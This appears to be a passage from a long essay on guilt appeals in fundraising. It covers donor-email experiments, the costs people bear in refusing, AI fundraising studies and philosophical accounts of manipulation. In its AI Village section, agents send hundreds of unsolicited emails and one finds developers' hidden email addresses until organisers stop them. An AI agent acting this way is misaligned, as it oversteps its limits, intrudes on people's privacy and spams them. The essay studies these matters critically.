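| Unsubscribed | 2.14% (186 people) | 3.67% (318 people) |

The two groups were almost the same size, so the reminder led about eight more people to unsubscribe for each extra donor. The rise in unsubscribes is statistically very clear, while the rise in gifts is borderline (p = .066). Some people may only have unsubscribed sooner, since the second email gave them another chance to do so and they might have left at the next newsletter anyway.

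In a second experiment, the charity emailed about 43,000 people and told a third of them that they would get only one email in the next three months. In that group, 44 people unsubscribed, compared with 71 in a group of the same size that was told only about the usual monthly emails. But when the next email went out a month later, 90 people in the first group unsubscribed, compared with 70 in the second. Over both emails, the totals were 134 and 141, so the promise may have done little more than delay people from unsubscribing.

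The charity also asked people why they were leaving. After that later email, more of them said they disliked being asked directly than said they got too many emails, and several added comments like "I decide myself, when I want to give". This sounds more like reactance than weariness, and emailing less often won't satisfy people who object to being asked at all.

The money lost through these departures is hard to estimate. The people who left had given less often than the others before the experiment. Afterwards their giving fell by an extra 0.62 kroner a month (about 11 US cents), but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Damgaard and Gravert use it to calculate that a regular email brings in 1.38 kroner per person now and loses 0.38 kroner later, if the charity discounts future income at 10 percent a year. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, Gravert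 puts the loss at a third of the gain.

These figures may make the reminder look better than it was. They use the departure rate from the second experiment, when about half a percent of people left. In the first experiment, the reminder led an extra 1.5 percent to leave and raised only 0.42 kroner more per person. Scaling up the second experiment's loss to match that departure rate gives a loss of about 1.2 kroner, which would mean the reminder lost money. The 0.42 kroner gain is also statistically uncertain, so the data don't show whether the reminder paid for itself.

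Some people also stop reading without unsubscribing, as Damgaard warns in Daniels's *Follow-Up Pitches Can Hurt Fundraising in the Long Run*. They still count as subscribers, so the charity may not notice that it has lost them.

### How a successful appeal can lose money

The numbers in this example are invented. The river clinic sends a guilt-inducing reminder to all 10,000 people on its email list. Forty people who would otherwise have given nothing give $25 each. Another 150 unsubscribe because of the reminder. If they had stayed, they would have given an average of only $4 a year each, because most people on the list give nothing in a typical year.

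| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gifts this week | 40 × $25 | +$1,000 |
| Gifts lost over three years | 150 × $4 × 3 | −$1,800 |
| Result for the clinic | | −$800 |

At the end of the week, the clinic's records show that the reminder succeeded. But the lost gifts add up to $600 a year, so after 20 months the reminder has cost the clinic more than it raised. By then, nobody is likely to connect the shortfall with one email. An AI agent that judges its messages by the gifts they bring in that week would conclude that it should send more reminders.

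The result depends heavily on how much the people who leave would have given. If each would have given $2 a year, the clinic would lose $900 over three years and come out $100 ahead. The Danish study could not establish that amount, and a charity can only estimate it by withholding the reminder from a random part of its list and comparing the two groups for several years.

### The people who say no

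Both versions of the example leave out the 9,960 people who received the reminder and gave nothing. Some of them felt guilty or annoyed, or spent a minute deciding, and a charity's accounts don't record any of this.

DellaVigna and colleagues tried to measure in dollars the discomfort of refusing a collector at the door. Their model assumes that this discomfort shrinks steadily as the gift grows and disappears at $10, a sum that many people gave. They write the discomfort of giving *g* dollars as *S* × (10 − *g*), and estimate *S* from how many people avoided the door and how many gave small sums. For the children's hospital, a popular local charity, *S* is about 0.375, so refusing outright costs a person the equivalent of $3.75, and giving $5 still leaves about $1.88 of discomfort. For the research centre, refusing costs only $1.44.

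The discomfort of everyone else outweighed the pleasure of willing givers, leaving the average household worse off by $1.10 when the collectors came for the hospital and by $0.44 when they came for the research centre. The hospital gained only $0.24 per household after paying the collectors, so each dollar it gained would have to do about $4.50 worth of good to make up for the residents' loss. A charity that treats malaria cheaply might well manage that, so a campaign could still be justified, but not just because it raises money.

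Other estimates are very different. Damgaard and Gravert put the cost of an email at 12.95 kroner, or $2.35, for each person who doesn't give. They infer this from the few who unsubscribed, but they assume the email annoyed everyone equally, including the 99.5 percent who stayed subscribed, so the estimate may be far too high for a typical reader. For the supermarket, Andreoni and colleagues value the time it takes to walk an extra 70 feet at about eight cents, and from this they assume that saying no costs people who don't avoid the collector about four cents on average. By their figures, the campaign did more good than harm if each donated dollar was worth at least 63 cents to society.

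The estimates differ almost a hundredfold, partly because a stranger on the doorstep is harder to refuse than one outside a shop. DellaVigna and his co-authors, writing for Oxford University Press (2012), expect their findings to apply to telephone campaigns and charity auctions, but less so to letters. None of these studies used appeals designed to produce guilt, which would presumably make refusing feel worse.

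Even slight discomfort matters when a message reaches thousands of people. If the clinic's reminder causes ten cents' worth of discomfort to each person who doesn't give, the total is $996. In the version where the clinic nets $100, each of those dollars would have to do about ten dollars' worth of good to offset the discomfort.

Letting people opt out reduces the harm. In the door-to-door model, the tick-box roughly halves the hospital campaign's harm to residents and slightly increases what the charity keeps, because the charity loses mostly small gifts. The charity's gain is less certain, since in the experiment average donations per household fell by about 30 cents when the flyer had a box, a result on the edge of statistical significance. A charity may therefore have to give up some income to spare people who don't want to be asked.

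### When another message costs nothing

The expense of fundraising used to limit how much of it charities did. The collectors in Chicago earned $9.50 an hour and visited about 20 households an hour, so each visit cost roughly 48 cents. By the model's estimates, visits for the research centre raised 33 cents each. The campaign therefore lost money, which gave the centre a reason to stop even if it cared nothing about the residents. If an AI agent could make the same request for free, the centre would keep the 33 cents and have a reason to continue, although the residents would be no better off.

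An AI agent comes close to this. Writing one more personal message costs it almost nothing, so nearly any chance of a gift makes the message worth sending. The sender also bears only part of the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 charities write to the same people. One extra appeal raises $1,000 for its sender but makes readers a little less likely to open anything from a charity, which costs each of the 100 charities $15. Together they lose $1,500, but the sender loses only $15 of that and comes out $985 ahead. Every other charity faces the same choice, so they all send the appeal and end up poorer.

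The Dutch evidence is a reason for caution here, because extra letters mainly reduced the sender's own later income. A charity that measures this loss has a selfish motive to send fewer letters. But the charities in that experiment had to print and post every letter, and their donors normally received little more than one letter a month from all five combined. Nobody has run a comparable test with messages that are free to send and senders that can keep asking indefinitely. Van Diepen and colleagues thought even paper mail justified caps on the number of requests, through self-regulation or government intervention.

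An agent could also use its records to ask less often. Gravert cites Duolingo, a language-learning app that tells people who ignore its reminders for five days that the reminders don't seem to be working, then stops sending them for a while. Most donors in the Danish study gave once or twice a year, so an agent could write to them only at those times. It would do so only if its principal wanted fewer, better-timed requests and not simply more gifts.

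### The AI Village's unsolicited emails

Easily sent messages quickly became a nuisance in the AI Village, whose agents later raised money for Doctors Without Borders. On 22 December 2025, its organisers asked ten agents to spend the week doing as many acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

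The agents carefully recorded whether each email had gone out but gave far less attention to whether anyone wanted it. One agent worked out how to find the addresses of developers who had hidden them from their public profiles. By Christmas Day a running tally had reached 157 acts, but the agents had only one confirmed positive response, from someone at a chair-caning business, which they took as encouragement.

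Then people complained. The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that they had discussed it. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, wrote "Stop." An organiser barred the agents from emailing anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and soon after from commenting or proposing changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents stopped and wrote a guide to kindness based on consent.

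These emails asked for no money and accused nobody, so the annoyance came from the contact alone. Each one took an agent moments to write, but its recipient had to read it, work out who or what had sent it, and decide whether to answer. A guilt appeal would add the discomfort of refusing. With just two complaints among hundreds of emails, an agent that counted only complaints could have concluded that recipients approved.

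In the 2026 fundraiser, the agents needed approval to approach people unasked, and according to Gemini 3.1 Pro, several of their requests were still waiting when the campaign had raised $320 from 12 donors. Requiring approval means that each message again takes some of a person's time, because someone has to read the request. The December rule, by contrast, protected only strangers, so it would not have helped the donors in the Danish experiments, who had all given the charity their email addresses.

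## What happens when the one asking is an AI?

In text conversations, an AI can raise more money than professional fundraisers, at least when the sums are tiny and the donors have signed up for a study. It is far less clear whether guilt contributes much to this, because most experiments on AI fundraising compare an AI with a human, or one style of AI with another, and few include questions about guilt or similar feelings.

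### An AI against professional canvassers

The strongest result comes from Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that set AI systems against human persuaders. In the last one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

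Most of the experiment's 2,888 participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser or the AI, usually for about ten minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so each percentage point in the results equals a penny.

| Who asked | Participants | Extra giving compared with the control group | 95 percent confidence interval |
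|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The AI's lead of 14.7 pence came mostly from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Since nobody could give more than £1, those extra givers can account for at most about 6 pence of the lead.

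The canvassers had good reason to try hard, because the researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. But they had to type their appeals, whereas on a doorstep residents can see and hear a canvasser and have to refuse in person. At that rate of pay, a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised less than 7 extra pence, which came out of a bonus the participants had only just received. The experiment is a good test of persuasion, but it is weak evidence of how much an AI agent could raise from people's own savings.

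In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, so there was no clear sign of either a lasting increase in generosity or a backlash. But one conversation is a weaker test of backlash than the repeated emails that led people to unsubscribe from the Danish charity's list.

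### Did guilt help the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to follow a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, which did not call for guilt. Yet when participants rated their conversation partners on seven ways of persuading, the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. These included emotional activation (stirring feelings such as empathy and outrage) and anticipated regret (getting people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act). Anticipated regret is close to anticipated guilt, although someone can regret missing a bargain without thinking they did anything wrong.

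These ratings are hard to interpret. The AI's largest leads were on helping people make specific plans (15.0 points out of 100) and on drawing them into a series of growing commitments (12.6 points), though nobody had told it to do either. Its lead on facts about impact, the strategy it had been told to use, came third at 10.3 points. Its leads on emotion and regret were smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's higher ratings on every strategy may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Someone who has just given away most of a bonus may rate whoever persuaded them highly on every strategy.

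The AI may also have made people feel some guilt just by stating the facts it was told to give, as the neutral version of the river clinic's appeal might.

The AI may also have strayed from its instructions and appealed to people's consciences. Checking this would require reading the conversations, but the researchers published only 24 examples from across the project. They withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy because transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

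Even if the AI made people anticipate more regret, the experiment can't show that this led them to give, because the researchers didn't vary anticipated regret separately from everything else the AI did. The result does show that an AI can raise a good deal of money without anyone telling it to make donors feel bad. A charity that rules out guilt appeals may therefore lose little.

### An AI told to evoke regret

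A companion study comes closer to a direct test. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 people, they gave the models eight sets of instructions. Under one set, the model had to lead people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. Under another, it had to stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images, and under a third, it had to give facts about the issue. The most flexible set described all the strategies and let the model choose.

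All eight raised the share of people who signed, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. The flexible instructions did best and the facts about the issue did worst. The regret instructions raised the share by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points, at most 4.4 points more than the facts did.

People mostly reported the experience that each set of instructions was meant to produce, which suggests that an AI can make people dwell on future regret when it is instructed to. But dwelling on regret added little to what the other approaches achieved. Turner and Rains found much the same for guilt in messages written by people, where appeals that raised more guilt were no more persuasive.

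The conversations affected signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. Those people are also the most likely to expect to feel guilty if they don't act. Someone who objects to how farmers treat pigs but has never done anything about it might expect to feel guilty about not signing a petition, whereas someone who sees nothing wrong with it has no reason to. An agent seeking easy donations would have reason to pursue sympathetic people who haven't given yet, who are also the most susceptible to guilt appeals.

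Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about research on guilt, most of which measures feelings, opinions or intentions rather than actions.

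In the first experiment, the 8,000 participants also received a bonus and could donate some of it to the organisation behind the petition. The AI raised the average donation by 8 pence, far less than in the Save the Children experiment, probably in part because it was asking for signatures rather than donations. The models also had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade anyone. A fundraising agent can't hide that for long, because it eventually has to ask for money.

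### Claims that donors can't check

Guilt that rests on a false claim is not fitting. The evidence suggests that donors can't spot such claims, which puts them at greater risk.

In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how strongly people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and people were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from them.

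An AI can also make far more claims than a person. In the experiments on political opinions, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised for eight hours with a coaching tool. They conclude that the AI's advantage probably comes from the quantity of information it provides.

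That explanation may not carry over to donations. In the petition experiments, packing a conversation with facts about the issue was a good way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Even if facts aren't what persuades donors, false claims are still a problem, because nobody can look up 37 claims in the middle of a chat, and a donor who feels guilty because of one of them will rarely find out whether it was true. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the risk of misleading donors depends heavily on which model a charity uses and whether anyone checks what it writes.

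### Gloomy chatbots

In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people from the EU and the UK each spent three minutes talking to one of eight chatbots that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. All eight ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic ones had instructions never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. All eight had instructions to make up realistic data and stories. Each person then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

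The chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on donations (p = .07). When Genç and colleagues compared the traits one at a time, people tended to give more to the pessimistic chatbots (p = .05), but this explained only about 1 percent of the variation in gifts. Authority and reasoning made no clear difference. Even if none of the three traits mattered, at least one comparison would look this strong about 14 percent of the time.

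The pessimistic chatbots had a clearer effect on how people felt. People trusted them less, thought them less competent and were in a worse mood after talking to them. This makes the donation results puzzling, because in general people gave about €0.97 more for each additional point of trust they reported in their chatbot.

Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have given to feel better. Psychologists call this negative-state relief, in which people in a bad mood help others to lift their own mood. This explanation would fit the German experiment, in which students who donated felt less guilty afterwards. But Genç and colleagues did not test whether mood led people to give. They also did not measure guilt, and a chatbot can express sadness about deforestation without implying that the donor has done anything wrong.

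The paper calls such designs "affective dark patterns", meaning that they influence people by making them feel worse. There is good evidence that these chatbots made people feel worse, but only weak evidence that this raised more money, and the money was virtual. If the same happens with real donations, a charity could easily adopt such a design by accident, because its records would show the extra income but not the lost trust.

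### Written appeals and personal details

Many of the messages an agent sends will be short and get no reply. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared social media posts written by people for six American cancer charities with posts written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Each reader saw six posts, with no indication of who wrote them, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

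In the first experiment, with 658 readers, the average AI post received 14.2 percent of the bonus and the average human post 12.7 percent. The human writers were 16 people with academic training in behavioural science. In the second, with 642 readers, the human writers were 164 members of the public competing for a $10 prize, and the averages were 13.3 percent for AI posts and 10.5 percent for human posts. Both differences are statistically significant, but the larger one is less than a third of a cent per post. Neither experiment included professional fundraising writers.

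The AI posts contained more positive and moral language than the human ones, and about the same amount of negative language. This is some evidence against guilt as the explanation for the AI's better results, but counting words is a poor way to find guilt appeals. "You opened our last message about them and gave nothing" is a guilt appeal with almost no negative words, and moral language can be used to praise a donor as easily as to accuse one.

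Caffier and colleagues also tested personalisation. They sorted readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religion, and showed them some posts written for their own group, some for no particular group and some for a very different group. An older, religious, conservative man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, well-matched posts raised no more than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second, well-matched posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for mismatched ones. Mismatched posts therefore raised less than generic ones only in the first experiment. Mismatching made the AI's posts seem less persuasive in both experiments, while readers rated human posts about the same whether or not they matched. Perhaps the AI tailored its posts more closely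 to their intended readers than people did, which made mismatches easier to notice.

Personalised guilt appeals carry a greater risk because they mention something the donor has supposedly done. A wrong guess about someone's religion is awkward, but telling someone they ignored an appeal when they had posted a cheque is a false accusation, and would probably do more damage than a post with the wrong tone. Accurate details can bother people too. In *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026), a survey of 1,020 American donors, 40.3 percent said they were uncomfortable with appeals personalised by AI.

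An agent that holds a conversation can also adjust its appeal to each reply. According to George Mason University (2025), information systems researchers Siddharth Bhattacharya and Pallab Sanyal see this as a benefit for charities, because a chatbot could fit its message to whatever is most likely to make a person act. Guilt will be the most effective appeal for some people.

### "I" or "she"

Whether a charity should tell a story in the first or third person may depend on whether a human or an AI is telling it. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking* describes three studies by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues. In the first, 345 people read an appeal for a fictional girl with a serious illness. The story was in the first or third person, and the researchers presented it as coming from a human or an AI fundraiser. Each reader had 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money, and could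 give some to the girl.

| | First person ("I need help") | Third person ("She needs help") |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

Saying "I" helped the AI by about 25 tokens and hurt the human by about as much, although Talhelm had expected it to make an AI seem strange. The standard errors imply that 25 tokens is roughly one standard deviation, or five times the average effect of a guilt appeal. That is a remarkably large effect for a change of pronoun, and another research team should try to replicate it. In the third study, with 663 people, the pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group instead of a named person.

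The second study traced the pattern to empathic concern, the sympathy people feel for someone who is suffering, rather than to how credible they found the fundraiser. So these appeals seem to have worked through sympathy, and the studies don't show whether the pattern would hold for guilt. They also can't settle whether an AI can honestly say "I lost my home".

In one supplementary result, people saw more manipulative intent in the same appeal when they thought it came from a human than when they thought it came from an AI. In the survey by Hibbert and colleagues, people who saw a charity's advertisement as manipulative felt less guilty. If both findings hold for guilt appeals, the same accusing sentence could make people feel guiltier when an AI sends it than when a human does, because they are less suspicious of the AI. Talhelm treats the difference in suspicion as an open question, and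 the prediction about guilt is even more speculative.

### What it costs to tell donors

Everyone in Talhelm's main comparisons knew when an appeal came from an AI. The researchers also tested AI messages designed to pass as human, which did worse. In other experiments, however, disclosing that an appeal came from an AI reduced donations to charities.

Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026) ran several of these, which the fundraising researcher Russell James summarises in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. In the first, labelling the image in a charity's Facebook appeal as AI-generated cut clicks by about 25 percent. In the next, people were less willing to donate when they learned that a charity had used AI to write its appeal. They thought the charity less sincere and more interested in financial targets than in helping people. Donations also fell when the charity said it used AI for routine work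 such as targeting donors.

The penalty disappeared when the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". It also didn't apply to businesses. When a charity sold a canvas bag to raise money for children, people paid less if the charity mentioned AI, but mentioning AI had no such effect when a company sold the bag. Donors seem to expect a personal sincerity from charities that they don't expect from shops.

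These results conflict with Talhelm's less than they seem to. Charities usually write about the people they help in the third person, and when Talhelm's AI fundraiser did so, it received 30 fewer tokens than the human one. The AI did well only when it told the story in the first person. Two earlier studies led by Larry Zhiming Xu, on people raising money for urgent medical care, also found that AI improved the appeals but disclosing its use eroded trust, according to Marquette Today (2024). Labels may matter less outside fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

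Donors' reluctance may not fade with time alone. Chappell and Koshy have asked a new sample of American donors the same questions each year since 2024. The share who are very familiar with AI has risen from 31.6 to 49.7 percent, but the share who say they would be less likely to give after a charity announced that it used AI has barely changed, from 31.4 to 32.3 percent. In 2026, only 11.0 percent said it would make them more likely to give. People may not act as they say they would in surveys, and Talhelm suspects that they are more open to AI than they admit.

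In the same survey, 77.0 percent of donors considered transparency about AI very important, and 70.2 percent were concerned about bots that pose as humans on behalf of a charity. But a third said that knowing about the AI would put them off, so a charity that thinks only about short-term income has a motive not to tell them.

Disclosure might also weaken a guilt appeal. Hibbert and colleagues found that people felt guiltier when they thought well of the charity, and disclosure without an explanation makes a charity seem less sincere. Readers can more easily dismiss "you gave nothing" when the sender doesn't seem to care. However, none of these disclosure experiments measured guilt, and the lower suspicion of AI that Talhelm found would tend to strengthen the appeal.

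### Can people feel guilty towards a machine?

In *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had people play games in which they divided money with either humans or machines. People felt considerably less guilt when they took advantage of a machine than of a human, but they envied both equally. This was years before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, so the difference in guilt may be smaller now.

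The machine lost out in those games, whereas a sick child loses out if a donor refuses an AI agent's request to fund the river clinic. The donor could feel nothing towards the agent and still feel terrible about the child. The 2016 finding therefore doesn't mean that donors are protected from most guilt appeals, which make people feel guilty towards the beneficiary and use the sender only to deliver the request.

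Whether the asker is an AI matters more for the discomfort of saying no, which led some people in the Chicago door-to-door campaign to give a few dollars. If people don't mind disappointing a machine, an AI agent would get fewer of these reluctant gifts and cause less distress to people who refuse. This might be one reason chatbots could raise less than people. *How Human–Chatbot Interaction Impairs Charitable Giving* (2022) reported such a drop and linked it to moral judgment.

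But people do get attached to chatbots. Genç and colleagues asked participants how close they felt to theirs, using seven pictures of increasingly overlapping circles. Each step closer was associated with about €1.00 more in donations, although generous people may feel closer to whoever is asking. In the Save the Children experiment, people found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but they may have thought it was human. The AI Village's donors knew they were dealing with AIs, and those who were fond of the agents might well have felt bad about letting them down.

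An experiment could separate the two kinds of guilt. Suppose the river clinic's agent writes "I was counting on you to help me reach my target" to some donors and "If you close this message too, you will know that a child went without" to others, and tells a random half of each group that the sender is an AI. If people feel little guilt towards machines, knowing this should weaken the first message much more than the second. An agent that learned from its results would then stop talking about itself and say more about the child.

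## When does an appeal to guilt become manipulation?

An appeal to guilt is manipulative if it depends on a lie, and almost every philosopher who writes about manipulation would agree. They disagree about truthful appeals that apply heavy pressure, exploit a weakness the donor hasn't noticed, or are sent only because they raise money. Experiments on perceived manipulative intent can't settle this disagreement, because people can resent an honest message or fail to notice a dishonest one.

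In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised 2026), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. Irving might charm her, nag her, exaggerate, threaten to end their friendship, or make her feel guilty about what she wants to do. People would ordinarily call any of these tactics manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to say what they have in common. Noggle adds that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

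### Influence that bypasses reason

One simple idea is that manipulators bypass a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of someone who prompts a generative AI to guilt-trip a person into donating to charity. The message works on the person's emotions, so it seems to bypass their reasoning.

If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, whether guilt appeals count depends on what "bypass" means. Taken literally, it covers influences such as a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without knowing why. It doesn't cover guilt appeals, because a donor who reads "You gave nothing" knows what the message says and can think about whether it is fair. On a looser reading, any influence other than rational argument bypasses reason, but then too much counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy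 gives three examples of what this reading would wrongly include, which are showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, and dressing up for a job interview.

An appeal to emotion is not automatically manipulative. A photograph of a child with malaria may help a donor grasp what the disease is like in a way that a number alone does not. Those who define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason can reply that appropriate emotions are part of good reasoning. But then they have to say which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is the question their definition was supposed to answer.

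Massimo Renzo replies, more convincingly, that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass it, so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. A donor might have excellent reasons to support the river clinic, yet give only to stop feeling accused. On Renzo's account, an appeal designed to make the donor give for that reason could be manipulative even if the gift was a good idea. Noggle objects that defenders of such accounts must still specify which reasons matter, since a person's moral reasons can conflict with their self-interest.

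### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A related article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A fundraising agent could do something similar if it learned that a donor gives more readily late at night and sent its messages then without revealing why.

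The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a guilt trip. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk takes the example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her how frightened her parents will be, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Mike seems to have manipulated Janice, although nothing about his tactic is hidden.

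Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But Mike's intention is obvious, and so is a charity's. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, as Mike could by saying he was just being honest about his worries. Noggle doubts that this fixes the account, because nagging and peer pressure work even when nobody could deny their purpose.

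Klenk's deeper objection is to Susser and colleagues' view that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. Whether a sender manipulated someone would then depend on how alert that person was. The view would also encourage governments to teach the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the people who do it. If a charity added the line "We wrote this message to make you feel guilty," its appeal might no longer be manipulation on the hidden-influence account, even if donors felt just as guilty and gave just as much.

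### Trickery and pressure

In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In his account, beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. They can do this by lying, or by using a guilt trip to trick the person into feeling inappropriate or excessive guilt.

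Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether a guilt appeal is manipulative. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that, on Noggle's version, manipulators must violate what they themselves believe the standards are. In Barnhill's story, Mike sincerely believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so he isn't manipulating her by his own standards, but he is by an objective standard if that much guilt is excessive. The same problem arises when a fundraiser tells comfortable people that they are responsible for children's deaths if they don't give, and sincerely believes it.

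The trickery account has trouble explaining nagging and emotional blackmail, which needn't involve anything false or inappropriate. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times a day hasn't tricked anyone. These cases suggest that manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is necessary but agrees to take it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. People who gave a few dollars to the door-to-door collectors in Chicago were in a similar position. A guilt appeal can create such pressure even when nobody asks in person, by making refusal feel bad and presenting a donation as a way to feel better.

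Pressure can't fully explain manipulation either, since a skilled liar may manipulate without applying any. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow narrows the claim further by requiring that the manipulator aim the pressure at a supposed weakness of the target. That would exclude a charity bell ringer who puts slight pressure on everyone who enters a supermarket.

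Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery causes a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure causes weakness of will, in which people act against their own better judgement. A donor who gives again while still thinking she can't afford to has made the second kind of mistake. But someone who pays ten dollars to end a week of pleading messages may be making a sensible bargain. If so, pressure doesn't always work through weakness of will. Noggle himself says he doesn't yet know whether people will accept this part of the theory.

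Other philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case. Shlomo Cohen thinks influences resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is wrong. A charity could do this without first defining manipulation.

### Indifference to reasons

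Klenk looks at why someone chose a method of influence rather than at what the method does to its target. In Klenk's definition, people manipulate when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for it. Klenk first called this "careless" influence but later preferred "indifferent" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy. Many plan very carefully and are indifferent only to whether the other person comes to see good reasons.

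This definition covers a fraudster who would tell the truth if it worked as well as lying, and parents who get a small child into bed by whatever means work. Klenk accepts this result because the definition doesn't imply that manipulation is wrong, and manipulation is often permissible with young children. But if ordinary parenting can be manipulative, then showing that a charity's appeal is manipulative doesn't yet show that anything is wrong with it.

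It can also be hard to tell whether a sender was indifferent. Klenk suggests comparing the message with the one that a sender aiming to show the recipient their reasons would have chosen. For the river clinic's first appeal, the neutral version could serve as that comparison. The clinic would have to identify the reason to donate that each accusation in the guilt version reveals.

### When is it wrong not to give?

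If a donor has done wrong, an appeal that makes them feel guilty may be accurate. The trickery account in particular can't be applied to charity without a view about when refusing to give is wrong.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that well-off people do wrong if they don't give money to prevent deaths from hunger and disease. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. His central principle, which Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* quotes in full, is that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Singer reasoned that death from hunger or disease is bad, and that well-off people can prevent some of it by giving away money they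 would otherwise spend on things that matter far less.

Singer's best-known example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference if the child is far away, or if other people could help but don't. Under a weaker version of the principle, people must give only until they would have to sacrifice something morally significant. Even that would require most well-off people to give much more than they do.

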